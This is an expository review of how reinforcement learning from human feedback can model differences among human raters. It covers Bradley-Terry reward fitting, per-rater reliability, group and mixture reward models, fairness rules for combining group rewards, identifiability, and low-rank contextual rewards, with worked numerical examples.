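# Modelling differences among human raters when learning from preference feedback

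## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what is lost when raters disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their outputs. Usually a person reads two answers to the same query and picks the better one, which is often easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, fit a scoring function to them, and then adjust the language model until it writes answers that score well.

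Raters are the people whose choices serve as training data. Users are the people the finished system serves, and most of them have never rated anything. The standard method fits one scoring function to all the raters' choices and ignores who made which. This can do harm when people want different things from an answer, though it does little when they differ only through carelessness. Some people want detail where others want two lines, and one grieving person may welcome an appeal to faith that another would find intrusive. Researchers have recently proposed many ways to build such differences into the scoring function.

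### From comparisons to a policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the procedure to train models that summarise Reddit posts. They showed raters pairs of summaries, asked which was better, and recorded each choice as a comparison. They then fitted a reward model, a function that takes a query and an answer and returns a number, to predict which summary a rater would choose. Finally, they adjusted the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to produce answers with high rewards.

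Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how choices arise from rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a query x and two answers y₁ and y₂ it sets

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

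loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower.

In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the reward in a simple form, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a vector of query-answer features and η is a vector of weights. The features typically come from the last layer of a language model (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). The reward gap between two answers is then η·[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)], so fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. Developers often retrain the whole network along with η, but the same reasoning applies.

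Developers train the policy to maximise expected reward minus a penalty, with weight τ, for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors instead of writing better answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it has the same problems when raters disagree.

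### Why only reward differences can be learned

A comparison gives information only about the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer leaves all the probabilities above unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each query. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

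A term that depends only on the rater, such as general generosity, adds the same amount to both answers' rewards and cancels when they are compared. A model can therefore learn how raters differ only through interactions between the rater and the answer. Age or education, for example, can matter only by changing how much some feature of the answer counts. If the two answers in a comparison never differ in some feature, a model cannot learn which raters care about it, however many comparisons it has.

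Comparisons also do not put different raters' rewards on a common scale. A rater with a slight but consistent preference makes the same choices as one with a strong preference. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) warn that learned rewards may differ vastly in scale between users, which disrupts later policy training.

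### What a pooled reward model loses

A pooled reward model is a single model fitted to all raters' comparisons without recording who made them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the drawback of pooling with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell people apart can either always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

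The pooled reward model's best fit here is a reward gap of only log(0.51/0.49), about 0.04, which is also what a population of nearly indifferent people would produce. The effect of this gap on the policy depends on the penalty weight τ. If the starting model writes the two answers equally often, the best policy under the penalised objective gives the 51% majority's answer 60% of the time when τ is 0.1 and 98% of the time when τ is 0.01.

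Barreto and colleagues turn the example into a game. Let z be one person's chance of preferring the first answer, and let E stand for the average over people. A player picks an answer, a user arrives at random, and the player scores if the user prefers that answer. A player who must pick before seeing the user can do no better than max(E z, 1 − E z). One who picks after learning who the user is earns E max(z, 1 − z), and

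E max(z, 1 − z) ≥ max(E z, 1 − E z).

This holds because, for each person, max(z, 1 − z) is at least z and at least 1 − z, so its average is at least the average of either. Some invented populations show when the gap is large.

| Population | E z | Pick before seeing the user | Pick after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has z = 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 51% have z = 1, 49% have z = 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
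| 60% have z = 0.9, 40% have z = 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| 60% have z = 0.9, 40% have z = 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |

People in the last population differ, but the gain is still zero because they all lean towards the same answer. The gain comes only from people who lean against the majority's answer. Each contributes 1 − 2z, where z is that person's chance of preferring the majority's answer. The two populations with an average of 0.51 look identical in pooled data, but a personal system adds nothing to the score in one and nearly doubles it in the other. To tell them apart, a developer needs several choices from each rater and a record of who made each choice.

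The after-the-fact score is an upper bound on what a real system can achieve, because the player in the game knows every z exactly. A real system must estimate z from a handful of comparisons, and its estimates will sometimes be wrong. Barreto and colleagues also show that when all raters agree, a model that allows for individual differences cannot predict better than a pooled one, and in general may need more data to predict as well.

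With more than two answers, the pooled model can rank one answer above another that most people prefer to it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people choose an answer over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward function that can take any shape. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of the time against either rival. Answer B wins only 40% of the time against A but always beats C, for an average of 70%. The pooled model therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B, and would rank A first if C were removed.

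The Borda count also doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly. If 80% of users each gain 1 unit from the change and 20% each lose 10, users lose 1.2 units on average, but the pooled model still favours the change.

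### A personal policy or a common one

Researchers who model raters' differences aim to build either a personal policy or a common one. A personal policy takes the user as an input along with the query, so two people who ask the same thing may get different answers. It is meant to reach the higher score in the game. A common policy treats all users alike, so its score in that game cannot exceed max(E z, 1 − E z), however well its builders know the raters.

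Raters' differences still matter when a single policy serves everyone, because its builders may want more than average success. They may also want to protect the group that fares worst, or to correct for raters who do not resemble the users. Liu and colleagues see the central statistical problem as deciding, before fitting a richer model, whether it should estimate an average reward, a subgroup's reward, one person's reward or some robust compromise.

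A method can help a common policy handle disagreement but do little to suit answers to individual users. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a spread of possible scores for each answer rather than a single one. The spread shows which answers people disagree on, so a cautious common policy can avoid them. But as Poddar and colleagues point out, it does not show what any particular user wants.

### The datasets, and which of them contain real people

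Most of the evidence comes from five datasets. Three record the choices of real people.

Researchers on personal rewards turn most naturally to the PRISM dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, surveyed their backgrounds and values, and recorded 8,011 conversations between them and 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own queries, and were asked to make many of them about values or controversial subjects. They saw up to four answers to the first query and rated each on a slider with a hidden scale of 1 to 100. Researchers convert these ratings into comparisons. The sample is English-speaking and skews White, Western and educated. There is also little data per person. When Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, divided 1,286 of the participants into raters and unseen users, they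 had fewer than four training examples for each on average. Because each query has only one rater, differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in topic.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both aims directly in *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk with several models without knowing which was which. One model was a personal policy with numbers learned for each participant, and another was a common policy trained on everyone's pooled choices.

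The Reddit TLDR dataset comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who report 64,832 comparisons between summaries. It includes worker IDs, which make it possible to study individual raters, and Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons. They count about 4,000 pairs per worker, more than the original total allows, so they presumably used a larger release. The raters are real people, but Stiennon and colleagues trained them to share the researchers' idea of a good summary and monitored their agreement. Raters matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. Some disagreement evidently remains even with shared instructions, and the dataset probably understates how much untrained people differ.

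Community Alignment is the largest of the three, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) built it because earlier collections showed raters answers that were too similar. They had surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries and found wide differences in the values people favoured in answers, while the answers from 21 language models covered only a small part of that range. In 60% to 80% of cases, four sampled answers included none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed "survival" values, meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security. Since raters can only express preferences among the answers they see, the team asked one model to write several answers at once that reflected diverse values. The median rater made 67 comparisons,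 against 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared queries, which lets researchers see people disagree about the same answers.

The other two datasets contain no individual human raters. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gathered 63,967 instructions with four answers each and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Others have added simulated users. Barreto and colleagues measured 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and defined each user by which of these they like and which they dislike. This gives 8,192 possible users, each of whom chooses without error. In a further test, they used eight existing reward models as the users. These models learned from real people's choices, but each averages over many people. They agreed so often that the team discarded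 every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the rest.

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) took 10,402 prompts, collected eight strong answers to each, and scored every answer with ten reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of that answer's ten scores. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares that add up to one. One setting controls whether a typical user follows a single reward model or blends all ten. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users closely resemble people.

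Such users are low-rank by construction. A table of their rewards, with a row per user and a column per answer, is the product of a users-by-ten table of weights and a ten-by-answers table of scores, so its rank is at most ten, even with a million users. A low-rank model, in which all interactions between people and answers pass through a small number of hidden dimensions, therefore has the right form for this population before it is fitted to any data. Success on PersonalLLM shows that a method can recover such structure from limited comparisons, but it is not evidence that real people's preferences have that structure. *PAFO* (2026) still draws 100 test users this way, with the setting so low that most of them follow a single reward model almost exactly.

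### Four ways to represent the differences

Researchers have taken four main approaches to how a reward should depend on the person. The first either keeps a single standard and treats raters as more or less reliable judges of it, or sorts raters into a few groups, each with its own reward. The second combines known facts about a person (the user context) with query-answer features through a low-rank matrix. The third learns a small set of shared reward features from all raters and gives each person their own weights on them. The fourth uses a person's past choices or a written description to infer what they want, and gives the result to the reward model as an extra input.

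## Raters as noisy judges of one standard, or as members of a few groups

Two raters may disagree about an answer because one of them judged it badly or because they want different things. Models with a single standard attribute the disagreement to errors in judgement, while group models attribute it to differences in taste. Fitting a model that treats all disagreement as error can amount to ignoring the people who disagree.

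### One reward, with a reliability for each rater

For some tasks a single standard is clearly right. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of couriers who judge which delivery routes are harder. The standard is the energy each route takes, which wearable devices could measure, but equipping every courier would be too expensive. Experienced couriers judge it better than new ones do. Counting everyone equally therefore wastes some of what the experienced couriers know, but new couriers still know a little, which would be lost if they were excluded.

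The remedy is to give each rater u a rationality parameter β_u in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(u chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ(β_u · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]), with β_u > 0.

The reward r is the same for every rater. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, a rater with a β of 3 picks the better answer 95% of the time, compared with 73% for a β of 1 and 55% for a β of 0.2. A rater with a β of zero chooses at random.

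Nobody knows the β's in advance, so developers estimate them together with the rewards. They alternate between improving the rewards with the β's held fixed and improving the β's with the rewards held fixed. Doubling every β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so developers must set the scale, for example by making the β's average 1. More reliable raters then have more influence on the estimated rewards. When two answers are close in quality, one choice by a rater with a β of 2 gives four times as much information about the gap as one by a rater with a β of 1. Xie and colleagues prove that if raters differ in reliability and the model is otherwise correct, estimating the β's gives strictly more precise scores in large samples than assuming that everyone is equally reliable.

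Reliability can also depend on the subject. A nurse may judge medical answers well and legal ones badly, which calls for a separate β for each rater and each type of query. Some researchers take raters' areas of expertise as known in advance. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead learn how reliability depends on facts about the rater, such as age or education. If c stands for those facts, they set

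β(c) = ψ₀(c) + γ·ψ(c),

where the developer chooses the functions ψ₀ and ψ beforehand and learns the weights γ from comparisons. The fixed part ψ₀ is there for a reason. Without it, one could double γ and halve the reward, or flip the signs of both, and no probability would change. Flipping the signs would turn the best answer into the worst.

This version can estimate the preferences of a rater who has made only a few comparisons, because it also draws on data from raters with similar backgrounds. It also yields confidence intervals for rewards. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true parameter in 94.8% to 95.8% of trials. A developer can pick the answer whose reward interval has the highest lower limit, to avoid answers that score well only because of estimation error. The guarantees depend on the fitting procedure starting close enough to the true values.

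### Correcting for how raters use a scale

Raters who give numerical scores can differ even when they agree about quality. One gives 90 to anything decent, and another never goes above 70. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such habits in PRISM's 1-to-100 ratings. The method describes each rater with a straight line:

rating = slope × (reward model's score) + offset + noise.

The offset is how generous the rater is in general, and the slope is how much their rating changes when the reward model's score rises by one.

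1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons.
2. For each rater, fit a line from the reward model's scores to that rater's own ratings. Each fitted slope and offset has a sampling variance V, which is large for people who gave few ratings.
3. Estimate how much raters truly differ. Fitted slopes vary partly through sampling error, so subtract the average V from their variance, and use zero if the result is negative. Call the remainder S. Do the same for the offsets.
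4. Pull each rater's estimate towards the pooled one. The final value is w × (the rater's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the pooled estimate), with w = S / (S + V).

Suppose the pooled offset is 60, a rater's own estimate is 80, and S is 100. If the rater gave few ratings and V is 300, then w is 0.25 and the final offset is 65. If the rater gave many and V is 25, then w is 0.8 and the final offset is 76.

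Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM raters. The root-mean-square error in predicting a held-out rating was 25.52 points with one common line for everyone, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with the separate lines pulled towards the common one, a reduction of 8.58% from the common line. The adjusted lines beat the common line from about five ratings per person, whereas unadjusted personal lines need about 20 to match it. With around three ratings, the adjusted lines do worse than the common line, and they made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. On another dataset, with a different reward model based on Llama-3-8B and trained to score coherence, the same procedure raised the error by 171%.

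Most of the gain on PRISM comes from correcting for raters' generosity. Correcting only the offsets cuts the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes cuts it by 0.74%. But generosity cancels when a rater compares two answers, and a line with a positive slope never changes which answer scores higher. The corrected scores therefore picked the rater's preferred answer exactly as often as the uncorrected ones, 68.34% of the time. On MultiPref, which has preference judgements but no continuous ratings, the error fell by only 0.47%.

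The correction changes the size of reward gaps, which matters when developers train a policy. The average logistic loss on held-out comparisons fell by 5.7%, although the loss on a typical comparison barely changed. In a small reinforcement-learning test, training collapsed with the uncorrected reward once the policy had drifted some way from its starting model, but not with the corrected reward. Raj also relabelled comparisons with the corrected rewards and trained new policies on them, which raised accuracy for unseen users by 8.8 percentage points with one base model and 12.9 with another. The correction barely changes each rater's ordering of answers, so these gains probably come from the relabelling itself rather than the personal part of the method.

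### When disagreement is error

Whether a reliability parameter is appropriate depends on why the developer consulted raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. In *extension*, they should answer as the system's designers would. In *evidence*, their judgements help establish some fact. In *authority*, they decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider public.

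Under extension, a rater who disagrees with the designers has made an error, because the designers' view is the target. The Reddit summary data fit this description, because the raters learned to apply the researchers' standard. Disagreement is also error when raters give evidence about something that doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether an answer is true. In both cases, it makes sense to trust the better judges more.

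Evidence can also be about what a community thinks, for instance whether people there would find an answer offensive. A 60–40 split is then what the developer wants to measure, and giving less weight to the 40% would distort it. Under authority, the raters' choices settle the matter, so there is no external standard for judging a rater wrong, but the developer still has to find a fair way to combine the choices. Coyne points out that agreement between raters is a sensible check of quality for extension and for plain facts, but not for community opinion or authority.

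In practice one comparison often mixes several of these, as when a rater responds to an answer's accuracy, tone and length together. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and handling each one according to the role raters play in it. A developer could then fit β's to the question "which answer is more accurate?" and use another method for "which answer would you rather get?", because there β would mostly measure how typical a rater's taste is.

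### What a positive β cannot represent

Suppose Ann picks the detailed answer over the short one 90% of the time, and Ben picks the short one 90% of the time. The product of β and the reward gap has to be about 2.2 to match Ann and about −2.2 to match Ben. The gap is the same for both, so one β would have to be negative. If both are positive, the model will predict that Ann and Ben lean the same way on every pair of answers, however much data it is fitted to.

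Suppose 80 raters are like Ann and 20 are like Ben. The fitted gap then favours the detailed answer. Any positive β would give Ben's choices a lower probability than coin tossing would, so the best fit sets Ben's β to zero, and Ben's comparisons stop affecting the reward. Ben ends up with the same β as someone who clicks at random, even though Ben's choices are highly consistent. If the two groups are equal in size, there are two equally good fits, one that follows Ann and one that follows Ben, and the starting values determine which one is reached.

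Allowing negative β's helps only with raters who reverse every preference. Liu and colleagues allow them when predicting reliability from facts about the rater, and interpret a value of zero or below as a sign of a non-expert or even an adversary. Ben is neither, and a negative β would also require him to prefer false answers wherever Ann prefers true ones. If he shares Ann's taste for accuracy but not for length, no single β will fit. With a separate β for each type of query, Ben can agree with Ann on medicine and disagree with her on recipes, but within each type he must still share all of her preferences or reverse all of them.

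### A few groups, each with its own reward

Group models give Ann and Ben different rewards. Each group k has its own reward r_k, and its members' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with that reward.

This is fairly simple if the developer already knows which group each comparison comes from. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study that case in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. They call the groups parties, and a party can be one person or a body of stakeholders represented by several raters. They fit all the parties' rewards together and assume they share a small number of underlying dimensions, so that one party's comparisons help to estimate another's reward. A low-rank model of this kind contains both the single standard with β's and the group model as special cases. The approach needs labels that group people with similar preferences. People who share a label such as nationality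 may disagree, and then their party's reward is just another average over their preferences.

Without labels, the developer has to infer the groups from the choices. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) both assign each rater to exactly one group. *MaxMin-RLHF* assigns each rater to the reward model that gives that rater's choices, taken together, the highest probability. It then refits each reward model to the comparisons made by the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

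Raters can be assigned to groups with much more certainty when each has made several comparisons. Suppose one reward model gives each of a rater's actual choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each a probability of 0.4. The odds in favour of the first model are less than 2 to 1 after one comparison and about 16 to 1 after five. The number of groups is harder to choose, and Park and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. With too few groups, people who disagree share a reward, and with too many, each reward is fitted to too little data.

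In their larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate users of two types with different preferences. The procedure sorted all 60 training users correctly after four rounds. They also tested a single reward model trained on pooled preferences from both types. With equal numbers of each type, it predicted 67% of one type's choices and 70% of the other's. When one type outnumbered the other by 10 to 1, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

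There is much less evidence from real raters. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, learned a vector for each of 21 workers from the Reddit summary data, used the vectors to split the workers into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. The pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the group models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. These gains are tiny, and all three models are barely better than chance on data where raters matched the researchers' own choices 77% of the time. The models had learned so little about good summaries that we can't learn much from them about whether the workers form groups.

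Assigning people to groups also means that a person belongs to the same group on every topic. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, drop that restriction and let the mix of rewards depend on the query:

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)).

A network computes the weights wₖ(x), which add up to one, from the query. For a coding question, it might put most of the weight on a reward for correctness, and for a bedtime story, on a reward for warmth. The team fits the whole model by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability, plus a penalty that discourages giving all the weight to one reward. The method doesn't need rater IDs. But for two of the three training sets, the team took ratings of answers on several separate qualities, turned them into comparisons and mixed them together. The rewards learned from those sets are therefore closer to different criteria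 than to different kinds of people.

Two people who send the same query get the same weights. The method addresses this in a second stage, which uses a small number of comparisons that come with context, such as an instruction or facts about the user. For each comparison, it raises the weights of the rewards that predicted the choice well and lowers the others. In the simplest setting, two rewards that start with equal weights and give the chosen answer probabilities of 80% and 20% end up with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The network then learns to produce these weights from the query and the context.

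Shen and colleagues also prove that if groups differ, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no amount of data removes. That error is best understood as the result of not knowing which group a person belongs to. Without that information, a mixture model predicts the same average probability on any one pair of answers as a well-fitted pooled model. The mixture does better only when there is some evidence of the person's group.

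### From several rewards to one policy

A developer with several group rewards can train a policy for each group. If everyone has to get the same policy, the developer needs a rule for combining the rewards, and Zhong and colleagues analyse three. The utilitarian rule maximises the groups' average expected reward. The Nash rule maximises the geometric mean, which for two groups is the square root of the product of their rewards. The worst-group rule, also called egalitarian or max-min, maximises the reward of the worst-off group. In an invented example with two groups and three policies, each rule can favour a different policy.

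| Policy | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 11 | 6.3 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 9 | 8.5 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Policy A wins under the utilitarian rule, B under the Nash rule and C under the worst-group rule. Policy A is very good for group 1 and nearly useless to group 2. Policy C treats them equally, but compared with A, group 1 loses 13 points and group 2 gains 5. The worst-group rule also ignores group size, so a group of 20 people could block a policy that suits 20 million. A developer who divides the population into smaller groups may find a new worst-off group and end up with a different policy.

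Comparisons don't fix the zero point or the scale of a group's rewards, so they don't determine the numbers in the table. If we multiply group 2's rewards by 3, B has the highest average. If we add 100 to every reward, A has the highest geometric mean. If we add 20 to group 2's rewards alone, A wins under the worst-group rule. None of these changes need affect any predicted choice, as long as group 2's β is divided by 3 in the first case. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to keep all rewards positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. A developer who adopts one of these rules because it is fair therefore also has to justify how it compares rewards across groups. The usual default is to fix every β at 1, which gives larger reward gaps to groups whose members choose more consistently, whether or not they care more.

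An explicit rule can also give raters a reason to exaggerate, since a group may gain by appearing worse off than it is or by overstating how strongly it feels. To address this, Park and colleagues propose a scheme that differs from ordinary annotation projects. Raters report how much they favour each answer and face charges designed to make honest reports their best strategy.

*MaxMin-RLHF* applies the worst-group rule during training. At each step, the procedure finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Chakraborty and colleagues first tried it with GPT-2 on film reviews, with 80% of the simulated raters preferring positive reviews and 20% preferring short ones. Training on a pooled reward gave positive but long reviews, while the worst-group rule gave reviews that were both positive and short. This is an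 easy case because a short review can also be positive.

The larger test used three pairs of simulated groups and a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 judging the answers to 50 queries against those of the untrained model. For the first pair of groups, the worst-group policy won 57.5% and 60.0% of the time. A policy trained on pooled data with a 10-to-1 imbalance won 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. But a policy trained on pooled data with equal numbers from each group won 56.0% and 52.0%. Across the three pairs, simply balancing the data recovered between about half and four-fifths of the minority's gain. With 50 queries, chance alone can move a win rate by roughly seven points, so these results don't clearly separate the worst-group rule from balanced pooling. (Training that protects the worst-off group reappears later as a defence against changes in who the users are.)

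The paper also proves what it calls an impossibility result. A policy trained on a single reward falls short of a group's ideal policy, and the shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. This explains why minorities do badly under pooling. But if two groups have different ideal policies, any common policy must fall short for at least one of them, whether or not it was trained on a single reward. The rule for combining rewards only determines which one and by how much.

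### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

All of this assumes that the developer can find the groups, and sometimes the data make that impossible. For example, if half the population gives answers A, B and C rewards of 8, 4 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 4 and 8, the two halves' preferences cancel exactly on every pair. The population's choices then split 50/50, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. Zhong and colleagues use the same example with smaller numbers.

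In the divided population, B is a compromise that gives both halves 4, and it wins under the Nash and worst-group rules, whereas A and C each leave half the people with nothing. In the indifferent population, any answer will do. A pooled reward model gives all three answers the same score, so the policy may end up producing A or C by chance even when the population is divided.

Two kinds of extra information resolve the ambiguity.

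| What the developer observes | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparisons: A chosen over B | 50% | 50% |
| Two comparisons by the same rater, A against B and B against C: the choices point the same way (A then B, or B then C) | 96% | 50% |
| Anonymous rankings of all three: B in the middle | 96% | 33% |

Rater IDs show which choices came from the same person, and a ranking of three answers contains several choices by one person. PRISM includes rater IDs, and its ratings of several answers to one query amount to rankings. Researchers who split those ratings into anonymous pairs lose both the IDs and the rankings.

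*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on when a mixture can be identified without rater IDs. A mixture is strictly identifiable if no other combination of rewards and group sizes would produce the same data, apart from renaming the groups. It is generically identifiable if that holds outside a negligible set of special cases. Bradley–Terry mixtures are not strictly identifiable, but a mixture of two groups is generically identifiable if there are at least five items and raters compare every pair. The even split between mirror-image groups is one of the special cases in which identifiability fails.

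Full rankings allow far more groups. With ten items, generic identifiability holds for up to 24 groups, although exceptions exist once there are six or more groups. These results are for fixed lists of items that many people judge, whereas language-model data usually have many queries with only one or two judgements each.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a result from other researchers that identifying the distribution of rater types requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. This seems to contradict the theorem about two groups. The likely explanation is that the theorem assumes there are exactly two groups and that each follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Under those assumptions, the exact shape of the logistic curve makes it possible to distinguish the groups without rater IDs. I don't expect real choices to follow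 the curve that closely.

Anonymous comparisons can still sometimes rule out a single standard. If there is one reward and every rater has a positive β, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Differences in reliability don't break this condition as long as the same mix of raters judges every pair, but differences in taste can. In the earlier population where 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, A beats B 60% of the time and B always beats C. The condition therefore requires A to beat C every time, but A does so only 60% of the time. Satisfying the condition is little evidence of a single standard, because the evenly divided population also satisfies it, with 50% on every pair.

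Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this test to the repeated choices of language models and rejected a single ordering in nearly every combination of model and task. They also fitted a mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine, a crowdsourced set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The fitted weights were spread as widely as they would be across about 2.6 equally common orderings. On simulated data, their method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five. The mixture model draws a new ordering for each comparison, regardless of who is choosing, so the human result could reflect two or three kinds of people, or people who each weigh the same few considerations differently from one dilemma to the next.

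## User context and query features joined through a low-rank matrix

Group models give everyone in a group the same reward. A developer who has facts about each rater can instead let those facts change how much each feature of an answer counts. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) does this with a method called LoCo-RLHF. The facts could affect the features in very many ways, so the paper assumes that all these effects pass through a few hidden dimensions.

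### The reward function

Let the vector c hold d_c facts about the person, and let φ(x, y) hold the d_φ query-answer features, as before. The reward is

r(c, x, y) = cᵀ Θ φ(x, y).

(Lee and colleagues write x for the context, s for the query and a for the answer, so in their notation this is xᵀΘφ(s, a).)

Θ is a matrix with a row for each fact and a column for each feature. Each entry is the amount by which one more unit of a fact raises the weight on a feature. For any one person, cᵀΘ is an ordinary vector of feature weights, so the Bradley-Terry model applies as before:

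P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = σ(cᵀ Θ [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]).

The singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, turns the reward into a sum:

r(c, x, y) = s₁(u₁·c)(v₁·φ) + s₂(u₂·c)(v₂·φ) + … + s_r(u_r·c)(v_r·φ).

Each term is one hidden dimension. The vector uᵢ combines the facts about a person into a single number, vᵢ does the same for the features of an answer, and the strength sᵢ weights the product of the two numbers. The number of terms, r, is the rank of Θ.

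Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question "What is a star?" A scientist may want to read about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old would rather hear about a glowing ball in the sky. Suppose the context holds two facts, age and science education, each scaled so that zero is average. The features are how detailed an answer is and how technical its vocabulary is. An invented Θ might be:

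| | Detail | Technical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Science education | 0.5 | 1.5 |

This matrix has two hidden dimensions, with strengths of 2 and 1. Multiplied out, the reward is

(age + science)(detail + technical) + ½(age − science)(detail − technical).

The first term matches people who are ready for a complex explanation with complex answers. The second represents a preference for detail in plain words among older people with little science education. Suppose the plasma answer scores 0.5 higher than the glowing-ball answer on detail and 1 higher on technical vocabulary.

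| Person | Age | Science education | First term | Second term | Reward gap | Chance of choosing the plasma answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| Scientist | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 85% |
| Retired person with little science | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

A rank-1 model that kept only the first term would get the child exactly right and the scientist nearly right, at 82%. It would put the retired person at 50%, because age and education cancel out.

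In this example, a person who is average in both respects has a context of (0, 0), so every answer gets a reward of zero for that person. To represent preferences that everybody shares, the context needs an extra entry that always equals 1. The matching row of Θ then holds the shared feature weights.

### How many numbers there are to learn

A full matrix has d_c × d_φ free parameters, while a matrix of rank r has only r(d_c + d_φ) − r². Specifying r directions for people and r directions for answers takes r(d_c + d_φ) numbers, but r² of these are redundant because different choices of directions can produce the same matrix.

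| Facts about the person | Query-answer features | Rank | Full matrix | Low-rank matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 | 3 | 580 | 138 |
| 50 | 4,096 | 5 | 204,800 | 20,705 |

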